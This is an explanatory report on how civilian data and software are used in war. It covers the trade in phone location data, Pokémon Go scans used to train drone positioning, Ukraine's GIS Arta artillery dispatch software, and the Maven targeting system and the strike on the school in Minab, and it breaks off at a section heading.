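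Even a strict ban on phones at work applies only inside the building. Staff at Germany's domestic intelligence agency hand in their phones when they arrive, but the German sample contained many location points from the agency's car parks and entrances. The journalists traced one phone that often appeared there to a home address, which they used to find the owner's name and holiday photographs.

The advertising ID is easier to deal with, and the US military services now say they have turned it off on the devices they issue. The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices amid Middle East targeting* (2026) reports that the Army has turned it off by default on Apple and Android phones since at least February 2026. The Air Force finished turning it off on its Windows and Android devices on 27 July. The Navy and Special Operations Command also confirmed the change in July. In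 April, CENTCOM had said that users of its government phones could still edit one of the advertising settings.

Zach Edwards, co-founder of a privacy company, told Reuters that the change would essentially keep these devices out of many brokers' bulk sales. Someone could still track the devices by combining their technical details with network data, but that is more complicated. Records from before the change are still on the market, and Galperin thinks they could be useful, though they don't show where anyone is now.

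None of this affects a soldier's own phone, which Galperin considers the bigger risk. In September, Wyden and Harrigan wrote that location data from military facilities was apparently still on sale. They suggested that some units had turned off the ID late or incompletely, that brokers had learned to manage without it, or that all the data now came from personal phones. They asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out by looking for the government's own bases in the datasets it had already bought.

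### Laws on selling the data

American law does little to stop the trade, but it restricts some sales abroad. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act limits what brokers may sell to certain countries, and a Justice Department programme restricts bulk transfers of sensitive data on national security grounds. Both are in force in late 2026. Sherman, who worked on the Justice Department programme, wrote in 2025 that the American rules mostly prohibit direct or nearly direct sales to a few countries, such as China. An adversary can get around them by buying through a chain of middlemen or setting up a front company in a third country.

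In 2023 he led a Duke University team that tested how closely brokers check their customers. The team bought data on serving American military personnel, partly through a server in Singapore with an Asian web address. The sellers did almost no vetting. Many records cost about 12 cents each, and one broker offered to skip the identity check if the team paid by wire transfer. This was before the new restrictions, which may have made some brokers more careful, but a front company that lies about its owners can look much like an ordinary customer.

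A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 strengthened a different part of the law, which covers phone networks. The court voted eight to one to back the federal communications regulator's effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, according to *location data*, by Bode, Cushing and Masnick of the technology site Techdirt. The ruling was not about apps or the brokers that buy from them.

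On paper, European law is much stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, consent is valid only if people know who will receive their data and for what purpose. Germany's federal data protection commissioner and other legal experts say the location trade does not meet that standard, because hundreds of companies may receive a record and resell it. But the authorities are short of money and mostly act when someone complains about a particular company. Enforcing the law against a broker in Florida is also difficult. Datarade is in Berlin, but the city's data protection commissioner takes the preliminary view that the GDPR probably does not cover it, because it only introduces buyers to sellers and never handles the data.

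Enforcement can work when the company is close to the source of the data. Netzpolitik.org's series *Databroker Files* reports that WetterOnline, Germany's most popular weather app, had shared precise locations without valid consent and tightened its privacy rules after a demand from the regulator. This case dealt with only one of tens of thousands of apps.

The trade continued after the publicity of 2024. In November 2025, netzpolitik.org and its partners published an analysis of new free samples covering a few weeks of 2024 and 2025 in Belgium. The samples contained about 9,600 signals from 543 devices inside NATO's headquarters in Brussels. The European Commission said it was concerned but saw no immediate need for a new law, and called on national authorities to enforce the GDPR better. In 2026 Germany's domestic intelligence agency warned defence companies that foreign spies could use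 location data to work out where employees live and how they commute. According to CSIS, the agency advised sharing less online, taking care when travelling and training staff regularly.

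## Pokémon Go scans and drone navigation

Players of the mobile game Pokémon Go filmed real places in return for virtual items. Unlike the records that data brokers sell, these films don't show people's movements. They helped train models that work out a camera's location from its images. Since December 2025 Niantic Spatial, which owns the models, has been working with Vantor, an American defence company, on navigation for drones, vehicles and soldiers when satellite signals fail. Several journalists covered the story in June 2026, including Schenck in *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?* (2026).

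### From a game reward to a trained model

Pokémon Go sends players to PokéStops, real places such as statues and fountains where they collect items. In May 2020 its developer, Niantic, announced that experienced players could choose to film these places for up to ten seconds at a time. In Pokémon GO's *Limited release of Reality Blending and PokéStop scanning* (2020), Niantic told players it would use the films to make three-dimensional maps and improve the game's effects. Niantic also promised to use software to blur faces and number plates, and not to link the films to player accounts.

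Players showed little enthusiasm for scanning at first because they got nothing for it, according to Mein-MMO's *You will now be rewarded for AR mapping in Pokémon GO* (2020). Rewards began in October 2020. Many later reports date them to 2021, when the game added a second incentive. Once players had scanned a PokéStop five times, it gave every visitor better rewards, which improved again after 10 and 25 scans.

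*Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) reported that by November 2024 Niantic had scans of 10 million places and was receiving about a million more scans a week, each with hundreds of images. The Dutch newspaper Trouw, which broke the military story, put the total at 30 billion scans. It must have meant images, the unit used in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots* (Gioino, 2026), because 30 billion scans would have taken more than 570 years to collect at a million a week.

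Niantic first used the scans to train small neural networks, each of which stores the appearance of one place in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It had trained more than 50 million of these networks, averaging about three million parameters each. Such a network can locate a camera only if the camera's view resembles the pictures used in training. If players filmed only the front of a church, the network cannot locate a camera behind the building. Niantic therefore began work on a "large geospatial model", which would learn from thousands of churches what the back of one usually looks like.

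In 2025 Niantic sold its games to the Saudi-owned company Scopely for $3.5 billion. The mapping business became Niantic Spatial, which kept the old scans but no longer receives data from Pokémon Go.

### How a camera finds its position

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite radio signals. These signals are so faint when they arrive that a jammer can drown them out, and a "spoofer" can imitate them to give the receiver a false position. Visual positioning avoids both problems because it locates a camera by matching its picture to a stored three-dimensional map.

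1. Software picks out features in the picture, such as the corner of a window or the edge of a roof, and describes each one in numbers that change little with the light or the angle.
2. It looks for the same features in the map, where each has known coordinates, and throws out matches that are inconsistent with the rest.
3. It calculates where the camera must be, and which way it must be pointing, for the features to appear where they do. That means finding six numbers, three for position and three for direction. Each matched feature supplies two, its place across the picture and its place up it, so three features are the bare minimum. In practice the software uses many more, because some matches will be wrong.

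Niantic's neural maps do the matching inside the network, without a stored list of features. The technique has many civilian uses. In 2019, Google was testing it to show pedestrians which way they were facing (Reinhardt, *Using Global Localization to Improve Navigation*, 2019), and Niantic Spatial supplies it to a company with about 1,000 delivery robots. Popular Science's *‘Pokémon Go’ players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images* reports that John Hanke, Niantic's founder, has said that making Pikachu run around realistically and steering one of those robots are the same problem.

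A drone needs such a fix because its other sensors drift. Suppose that a drone knows its position to within 5 metres when jamming begins, and that from then on it overestimates its speed by 0.5 metres per second. After *t* seconds, its error could be as large as

5 + 0.5 × *t* metres.

That is 35 metres after one minute and 305 metres after ten. A drone that relies on accelerometers alone can do much worse, because its position error grows with the square of the time. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts it off by 18 metres after one minute, but by 1,800 metres after ten.

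If the drone is 100 metres up and its camera picks out a crossroads 10 degrees forward of straight down, the crossroads is 100 × tan 10°, or about 18 metres, in front of the drone. The map contains the crossroads' coordinates, so the drone can calculate its own. If the fix is accurate to 1.5 metres, the error falls from 305 metres to 1.5 and then starts growing again. With a fix every ten seconds, the error never exceeds 6.5 metres. The drone can also use the correction to find the cause of the drift, since an error of about 300 metres after 600 seconds suggests that its speed estimate was wrong by 0.5 metres per second.

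### What the companies measured

The 5-metre and 1.5-metre figures in this example come from Niantic Spatial's *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground* (2026), an edited conference discussion between staff of the two companies. They gave 5 metres as the typical GPS error in good conditions, and said that early tests of the combined system had cut the error by up to 70%, to roughly 1.5 metres "in many scenarios".

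Niantic Spatial's *Precise visual-based positioning anywhere in the world* claims greater accuracy for one task, locating devices on the ground with maps made by drones. In tests, the system was within half a metre of the true position and half a degree of the true orientation, though the company says this is not a universal guarantee. All these figures come from the seller, which does not give the number of trials or their conditions. Accuracy also depends on the map. Vantor says its terrain model is accurate to 3 metres, so an error as small as 1.5 metres would be surprising where that is the only map available.

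The companies admit that the system has trouble with dense trees, open sea, desert and the insides of buildings nobody has filmed. War probably adds another difficulty, because shelling can destroy the buildings that the software is meant to recognize.

### Whose map guides the drone

Videos recorded by Pokémon Go players may matter less to drone navigation than the headlines suggest. Vantor (2025) announced that Niantic Spatial would locate people and vehicles on the ground, while Vantor's own software, Raptor, would locate aircraft. Raptor compares the view from a drone with a terrain model that Vantor built from more than two decades of satellite images. A video of a fountain filmed at head height would be of little direct use to a drone flying at 100 metres.

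The players' scans could help indirectly. The partnership aims to give a drone and a soldier shared coordinates, so that each can send the other an object's location. If the soldier's device relies on models trained with the scans, players have contributed to that exchange.

Both companies told Taylor (2026), in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*, that Vantor had not received the ground scans, but that the scans had helped train Niantic's models. Niantic Spatial told the gaming site Kotaku that sharing the scans was not part of the agreement, and that its models are not copies of the scans and cannot be used to access them. The only transfer of map data that the companies describe is from Vantor to Niantic Spatial, whose positioning system now uses Vantor's terrain map, according to Niantic Spatial's *Ground Truth*.

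The drone news site DroneXL, summarising Trouw's report, says that Vantor promised not to use the game's data but would not say whether the model it plans to deploy had already been trained on it. Vantor could keep that promise and still use a model trained on the data, because a company can share a trained model without sharing the videos used to train it. Niantic Spatial also offers its positioning system directly to armed forces, and in May 2026 it announced that the system had been rated "Awardable" on Tradewinds, a Pentagon marketplace. The rating makes it easier for military buyers to award a contract, but does not mean that anyone has bought the system.

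### What the players agreed to

Niantic Spatial points out that scanning was voluntary and that players accepted the terms. Players had to opt in, film a place and upload the result to contribute to the models; walking around with the game open did not count. The licence in Niantic's terms of service is broad enough (Niantic, 2025). It is perpetual and transferable, and it covers the products of any company that receives the films. The terms of Ingress, Niantic's earlier game, already included a similar licence in 2017, when the United Nations' intellectual property agency discussed them while writing about who owns the places that players submit (WIPO, 2017).

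Critics answer that hardly anyone reads such terms and reading them would not have helped much. Iris Muis, a data ethics expert at Utrecht University, told Trouw that users cannot imagine how a company might use their data years later. Floris De Hingh, a Dutch player who had scanned the inside of his flat, said he "was just playing a game."

The critics have the stronger argument on this point. In 2020 the game told players that the scans would lead to better effects. Brachmann and Prisacariu's 2024 article disclosed that the scans were training AI and mentioned robotics, logistics and autonomous systems, but no military use. Players consented to the filming and, formally, to almost any later use of the scans. That doesn't mean they would have objected to military use. Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, called the episode a red flag but also said it would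 be good if the technology helped Ukraine defend itself.

### Why a scan is hard to trace

Van den Hoven thinks the system could not have developed so quickly without the players. That is plausible, but an outsider would struggle to prove it for any particular model. During training, each picture changes many parameters slightly, and later pictures change them again. The finished model contains no record of which picture caused which change.

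Testing the model can show whether it learned from the scans, but only in unusual cases. For example, if it could work out a camera's position inside De Hingh's flat, it must have learned from pictures of that flat, which few people besides him could have taken. Locating a camera near a famous fountain would not settle the question, since the model could have learned from tourists' photographs or a customer's survey. The source of a general skill, such as guessing what the back of a church looks like from the front, is even harder to identify. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the scans and compare the two versions, but this is expensive and only the owner can do it.

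DroneXL concludes that Vantor's denial can't be disproved. That is nearly true for outsiders, but a company that keeps proper records knows which datasets it used and which earlier model it started from. An auditor with access to those records could check the denial without analyzing the model itself. Niantic Spatial has said only that scans went into an "early version" of its navigation model and that no single source defines the model.

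### What is missing from a weapon

A visual positioning system only estimates where a camera is and which way it is facing. Niantic Spatial says its product feeds those estimates into a vehicle's existing navigation system. To make a weapon, someone would have to add an aircraft, a target, a warhead and the authority to strike. On the six-step scale, visual positioning helps with matching a weapon to a target, because a drone that can fly through jamming can reach more targets. It does not help with identifying or recommending anyone as a target, but it does make the drone more likely to reach the target after release.

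An army at war already has aircraft, warheads and the authority to use them. Jamming may be its main remaining problem, but it can solve that without Niantic. DroneXL reports that the Ukrainian company FirePoint, which builds 200 strike drones a day, went through seven generations of navigation systems in about three years and now uses a cheap night camera to navigate by matching terrain. Russia has used a similar method. As of June 2026, Niantic Spatial and Vantor both described their partnership as at an early stage, and there is no public evidence that an armed drone has flown with their joint system.

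### The speed limit on satellite receivers

Export law creates a technical barrier in satellite navigation. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an understanding among 35 countries, governments control exports of receivers that are designed for aircraft and can work at more than 600 metres per second. An older version of the rule combined a speed of about 515 metres per second with an altitude of 18 kilometres. Manufacturers that want to sell ordinary receivers freely therefore program them to stop giving positions beyond such limits. Some receivers cut out at the altitude limit alone, so they stop working on hobbyists' weather balloons, which fly slowly but very high.

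This makes it harder to put a cheap receiver in a ballistic missile, but not in a propeller drone, which may fly at 50 metres per second.

The rules do cover some visual navigation. The same regime lists equipment for "scene mapping and correlation", because cruise missiles were comparing camera pictures with stored images decades before Pokémon Go, but the entry covers only equipment designed or modified for large, long-range missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar understanding about arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, covers the source code of some very accurate navigation systems that use stored terrain maps. Source code is a program in a form people can read, and it is not clear that a trained model's parameters fit that definition.

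A model built for delivery robots fits neither entry well. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule on exporting the parameters of trained models, but it covered only models that took an enormous amount of computing to train, and in May the government said it would rescind the rule. The international lists had no entry for trained navigation models in 2025, and the 2026 reporting on Niantic and Vantor mentions no new one. American exporters may still need a licence if they know that a buyer will use an otherwise uncontrolled product in certain missiles or drones, but this requirement does not apply to Vantor's sales to American forces within the United States.

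It would also be hard to build a speed limit into such a model, because the calculation is much the same whether the camera is on a pizza robot or a drone. The supplier could instead refuse to serve a customer. PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones* reports that Niantic Spatial told the gaming site IGN it would work with customers to ensure uses that uphold human rights. The company could enforce this most easily when the model runs on its own servers and the device has to send in its pictures. But it also offers a version that runs on the device without a network, which an army would want where the enemy is jamming radio links.

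## Dispatch software and Ukrainian artillery

Artillery commanders have to decide which gun should fire at which target, much as a delivery firm decides which van should go where. A Ukrainian program called GIS Arta ("Geographic Information System Art for Artillery") helps them do this. Journalists often call it "Uber for artillery", after the app that sends drivers to passengers, and its makers use the label too, according to Gaafar, in *Nazywają go "Uberem artylerii". Ten system pomaga gromić Rosjan*. The likeness covers only one step, matching weapons to targets, so the label overstates how close a delivery company's software is to being a weapon.

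### Who built GIS Arta

Ukrainian programmers began work on the software in May 2014, soon after Russia seized Crimea, with help from British digital mapping companies, according to *What Ukrainian developments help the army at the front* (2024). The Finnish newspaper Ilta-Sanomat's *Ukraina käyttää Uberin kaltaista ohjelmaa tykistöiskun tilaamiseen* dates the software's first presentation to 30 May 2014. Two of the developers, identified only as "Volodymyr" and "Viktor", spoke to The Times in May 2022.

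Some accounts credit a different person. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) names Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer who taught himself to program, and says that GIS Arta evolved from his program ArtOS. But the ArtOS website (2017) announces that program's first presentation in October 2017, more than three years after GIS Arta's, and the army had not yet tested ArtOS by then. Dev.ua's profile of Sherstyuk, *Ukrainian developer invested over $100,000 in MilTech applications*, lists an artillery calculator, a messenger, a map program and ArtOS among his work, but not GIS Arta. New America has probably confused two projects.

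### What it does, and how fast

Drones, radars, rangefinders and soldiers with smartphones supply enemy positions to GIS Arta, which works out which nearby mortar, gun, rocket launcher or armed drone best suits each target. New America writes that artillery units mark themselves as free for "jobs", as Uber drivers do, and that when a user selects a target, the screen highlights the units within range. The program can also give several guns the same target and time their shells to land together. Ilta-Sanomat reports that the order to fire always passes through headquarters.

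GIS Arta's best-known use came on 8 and 9 May 2022, when Ukrainian forces destroyed much of a Russian battalion that was trying to cross the Siverskyi Donets river. Volodymyr confirmed that the software had held information about the crossing and had matched targets with weapons, but he added that "we cannot say that only this was used", according to Kim in *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*. The developers keep the number of units that use it secret. One of them told The Times that the number was large, but a developer has an interest in saying so.

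The Times also reported that GIS Arta cuts the time between learning an enemy's position and starting an attack from 20 minutes to one or two. New America gives a figure of 30 to 45 seconds, but only for the time until a unit has its mission. A NATO official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”* said Ukrainian soldiers prepare one type of howitzer in 50 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for German and Dutch forces. These figures measure different things, and none comes from a trial comparing the same crews with and without the software.

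A large time saving is still believable, because soldiers who use other software describe something similar. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report on the newer system Delta, cites a battalion's chief of staff who says the first artillery rounds now follow a sighting after three to five minutes, down from at least 20. The old delay came largely from a chain of radio calls, during which the target often vanished. An experienced officer can choose between a few guns in seconds, so most of the saving probably comes from the shared map and data links, and little from the Uber-like calculation.

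### Code or only an idea

Isegoria's blog post *No Western artillery system is as capable* (2022) states that GIS Arta's software is modelled on Uber's, but offers no evidence. Fuller accounts of the program's origins mention no code from Uber or any other dispatch company, and its British partners specialised in maps. People also apply the Uber nickname to Kropyva, a separate program by the volunteer group Army SOS. Cooper does so in *….and now something entirely different…*. The nickname helps newcomers understand what such programs are like to use, but it is poor evidence of where they came from.

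GIS Arta does use civilian equipment. It runs on ordinary laptops, tablets and phones, and many units connect through Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service. But no one has shown that it shares anything with ride-hailing software except an idea, which could be adopted without buying or stealing any code. The American mathematician Harold Kuhn published a practical method for this kind of matching in 1955, long before Uber existed, and it later emerged that Carl Jacobi had solved the problem in the nineteenth century.

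### Three taxis and three customers

Mathematicians call matching vehicles to customers an assignment problem. The vehicles are the rows of a table, the customers are the columns, and each cell holds a number for that pairing, in this example minutes of driving. The task is to choose one cell in every row and every column so that the total is as low as possible.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 |
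|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Taxi B | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Taxi C | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Sending taxi A to customer 2 (4 minutes), B to customer 1 (3 minutes) and C to customer 3 (5 minutes) takes 12 minutes of driving in total. Choosing the shortest remaining drive each time takes 16 minutes, because A goes to customer 1 (2 minutes) and C to customer 3 (5 minutes), which leaves B with a 9-minute drive to customer 2. The first plan adds two minutes to A's drive but saves six on B's.

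With three taxis there are only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible assignments, so a dispatcher can check them all. With 20 taxis there are about 2.4 quintillion. Kuhn's method avoids the search by using a simple fact: every complete assignment takes exactly one cell from each row. Subtracting the same number from a whole row therefore lowers every possible total equally and leaves the best choice unchanged. The same is true of columns. Subtract 2 from row A, 3 from row B and 5 from row C, and then 2 from the column for customer 2:

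| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi A | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Taxi B | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Taxi C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The subtractions have taken 2 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 12 minutes off every possible total. Since no cell is below zero, no assignment can total less than 12 minutes. The zeros for A and customer 2, B and customer 1, and C and customer 3 make up a complete assignment, so 12 minutes is the minimum. In most larger tables, the zeros do not include a complete assignment at first, and the method keeps adjusting rows and columns until they do.

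### Three guns and three targets

The same table can describe artillery if the rows are guns, the columns are targets, and the numbers are the minutes until each gun could fire at each target. The arithmetic is the same, so gun A takes target 2, gun B takes target 1, gun C takes target 3, and the total is again 12.

| | Taxi firm | Artillery |
|---|---|---|
| Row | A taxi | A gun |
| Column | Someone who has ordered a taxi | Something an observer has reported |
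| Number | Minutes to the pickup | Minutes until the gun could fire |
| Impossible pairing | Too many passengers for the car | Target out of range |
| Result | An address for the driver | A recommendation for the commander |
| Cost of a false entry | A wasted drive | Possibly the lives of people at the wrong place |

Artillery fits this table less well than taxis do. A commander may assign several guns to one target and none to another, and shells miss. If two guns each have an independent 50% chance of destroying a target, together they have a 75% chance, not 100%, so the planner can't add up the cells. Military mathematicians use a harder version, called the weapon-target assignment problem, in which each target has a value and the goal is to maximize expected damage. Someone has to set those values, which is a military judgment. GIS Arta may do something simpler than either version, such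 as ranking the weapons in range for one target at a time.

### What the table leaves out

The calculation assumes that the targets in its columns have been correctly identified. The table would look the same whether target 2 was a howitzer or a farmer's lorry. An enemy hides and sets up decoys, unlike a taxi passenger, who wants the driver to find them. Delta had this problem in its early years, when it was mostly a digital map on which personnel recorded Russian positions. TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* reports that too few people checked the entries, and commanders found it hard to tell which of the vehicles on the map were real.

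A gun crew often cannot see its target and needs a direction and an elevation for the barrel, which depend on the terrain, the weather, the gun and the shell. A delivery company's routing program does not calculate these, and Ukraine has separate software that does. According to a survey by the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a program called Armor covers more than 60 types of weapon and 100 types of ammunition, and Kropyva also began as a ballistic calculator.

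The table also lists only the guns and the targets, so GIS Arta's makers had to add friendly troops, whom the program can warn if it predicts that a missile will land near them. They also coloured schools and hospitals on the map so that commanders would avoid them. The colours help when a building's use is known and stays the same, but they can't show that a family has moved into the cellar next to the target.

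When the internet failed in parts of Ukraine in the first days of the 2022 invasion, units there could not use GIS Arta until Starlink terminals arrived. A working connection is also a risk, because an intruder could use it to learn where the guns are. The makers encrypt the map and the messages, and Gaafar reports that they can lock every device within ten minutes of a request. In 2016 the American security company CrowdStrike claimed that Russian hackers had found Ukrainian guns through an artillery program. GIS Arta's makers denied that this had happened to their program, and many Western experts doubted CrowdStrike's claim.

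Even with all of this in place, GIS Arta only displays a recommendation. An officer has to order the attack, and a crew has to load, aim and fire, then move before the enemy shoots back. On the six-step scale from observing to releasing a weapon, GIS Arta helps people observe, but its main role is in the fourth step, matching. Headquarters and the crew carry out the fifth and sixth steps.

### Delta and remote-controlled howitzers

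By 2025 other software was more prominent. In a Ukrainian defence ministry survey of about 10,000 service members, Delta, Kropyva and an air-defence program called Virazh-Tablet were the most used, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Delta had about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022. TechRadar now puts the number at more than 200,000. The defence minister approved Delta for all levels of the armed forces in August 2025.

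Delta combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images, and it supplies much of the information that is treated as given in the assignment problem. An AI program called Avengers searches the video for vehicles. The ministry says Avengers finds 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video. A person then checks each detection and labels it, as "unknown" if necessary, before it goes onto the shared map, according to the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, an account by an American army pilot who spent six months with the military mission supporting Ukraine. In August 2026 the ministry revealed SPECTR, a chatbot that answers questions using Delta's data. Commanders were soon to try it out when planning attacks.

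The pilot attributes much of Delta's speed to Ukraine's decision to let the commander responsible for an area attack a valid target without asking a distant headquarters. A person still gives permission, but in the pilot's example the commander has delegated that authority before the target appears. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that AI in Ukraine mostly speeds up data handling, while human operators keep control of lethal decisions.

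The gap between dispatch software and the guns is also narrowing. In April 2026 the Ukrainian company Antabos presented KRIP-A, which puts reconnaissance, command and direct control of howitzers on one network, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026). If it works as advertised, an instruction can go to the gun's own controls instead of to a crew with a radio. That would remove a technical barrier at the sixth step and make the officer's order more important. But Antabos had to build equipment for howitzers to do this, and better dispatch software would not have provided that equipment.

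Delta now handles deliveries too. Its new Order Desk lets soldiers request supplies and track them to their positions, and in its first six weeks it handled more than 10,000 orders weighing nearly 500 tonnes, according to UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje*. Dispatch methods transfer almost freely between civilian and military use. A parcel company that wanted to direct artillery would already have the mathematics, but it would lack confirmed targets, guns and an officer entitled to order an attack. Ukraine's army had the guns and officers in 2014 and has spent much of the time since then working on the target data.

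## Maven and the strike on the school in Minab

GIS Arta's calculation treats every target in its table as real. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was on the American forces' target list, which had gone through the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. Unlike GIS Arta, Maven also suggests what to attack.

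### From 150 data inputs to a ranked list

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Google worked on it at first and then withdrew, and Palantir has since turned it into a much broader product. It now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026. The program has to match records that concern the same thing. A radar signal, a satellite picture and an intercepted call may all relate to one missile battery, which should appear as one object on the commander's map.

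Maven's inputs include radar signals, drone and satellite images, and electronic communications. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) also lists social media and data brokers as sources, so the inputs may include phone records from the advertising industry. No report suggests that such records played a part in the Minab strike.

From this combined picture, Maven can list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. It finds the friendly unit best placed to attack each one and proposes a munition and a direction of approach. After a strike, it reviews the damage reports and draws up a new list. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this, according to Klare. Now they can pick a target and a way of attacking it by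 clicking on one screen.

Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, partly because they had to assess how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Staff would presumably have spent some of the lost hours looking at individual targets, which was not the case with the radio calls that GIS Arta replaced.

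Maven has at times been poor at recognising objects. The Brennan Center writes that in 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. This weakness probably mattered little at Minab, because the military had known the building's location for years but was wrong about what the building was.

On the six-step scale, Maven helps observe, identify and recommend targets and match weapons to them. People still authorise the strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a March 2026 Washington Post report, explains that someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and usually a three-star commander approves it. A launch crew then fires the weapon.

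### Gotham and Claude

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Palantir built Maven on top of Gotham, a platform that police forces and private companies have also used. Gotham links records. A detective might want to connect a number plate, a phone number and an address to one suspect, and a targeting officer needs the same kind of link between a radar signal and a satellite picture. Little of the underlying method is specific to either use. Each customer supplies its own data, and the military version adds functions, such as choosing munitions, that a police force doesn't need. Gotham isn't a clear example of a civilian program adapted for war, though, because Palantir first built it for intelligence agencies.

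The role of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, is less clear. Albergotti writes that Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, and that Maven uses the results. Klare describes a larger role, writing that the military merged Claude with Maven in late 2024 and that commanders can use the combined system to generate and rank lists of targets. The Brennan Center says the military also uses Claude to simulate battlefield scenarios. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Washington Post.

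These accounts are compatible, since a model that summarises the documents behind a target can affect how important the target looks. But no public account shows that Claude chose the school, ranked it or summarised its file. By the time of the strike, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use, and the government was starting to replace the model.

### How the school stayed on the list

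In satellite images from 2013, the school building stood inside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Starting in 2015, a wall separated the school from the base, and the school got its own entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to the Washington Post's analysis. Bloomberg found from commercial images that this work appeared complete by 2017. A play area was visible on Google Earth that year, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

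The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of CENTCOM, the command that ran the American campaign. The same person said the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts.

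At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded remarks about them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN investigation, says that a separate surveillance tool also picked up the changes but that its findings never reached the database. That may be the same episode or a second missed chance to correct the entry, which still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility seven years after the analyst's remarks.

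The Guard's naval division was high on CENTCOM's list in February 2026 because the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. The ranking may have worked as intended, because the planners were looking for Guard naval bases and the database described the school as part of one.

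Several things then made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, whose staff check who lives and works around a target. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts had reduced several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from any civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site.

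### The morning of 28 February

Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. After the first strikes elsewhere in the country, staff had begun calling parents to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak told the Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door for his sons, aged seven and eight, when the first explosion threw him backwards. Both boys died. A local media organisation with government ties was present at the interview, but his timing fits that of a United Nations fact-finding mission, which put the attack between 10:30 and 11:30.

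YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an activist outlet's article that quotes the UN mission's report at length, describes seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, rather than being hit by missiles aimed at the base.

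The dead still have no final count, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives two of the more precise counts, one from the Minab prosecutor and one from independent investigators. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the mission's rounder figures.

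| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| UN mission | More than 150 | About 120 | Global Issues |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most | Gulf News |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | The New Arab |
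| Iranian state media, in March | At least 175 | Many | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The total of 182 is the sum of 168 children and 14 teachers. The Associated Press, citing the same kind of source, gives 168 as the total, so one of the two reports is probably wrong about what 168 counts. A total just above 155 is the most believable, because the detailed counts are close to each other and the prosecutor's includes a breakdown by occupation.

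### Old data, software or haste

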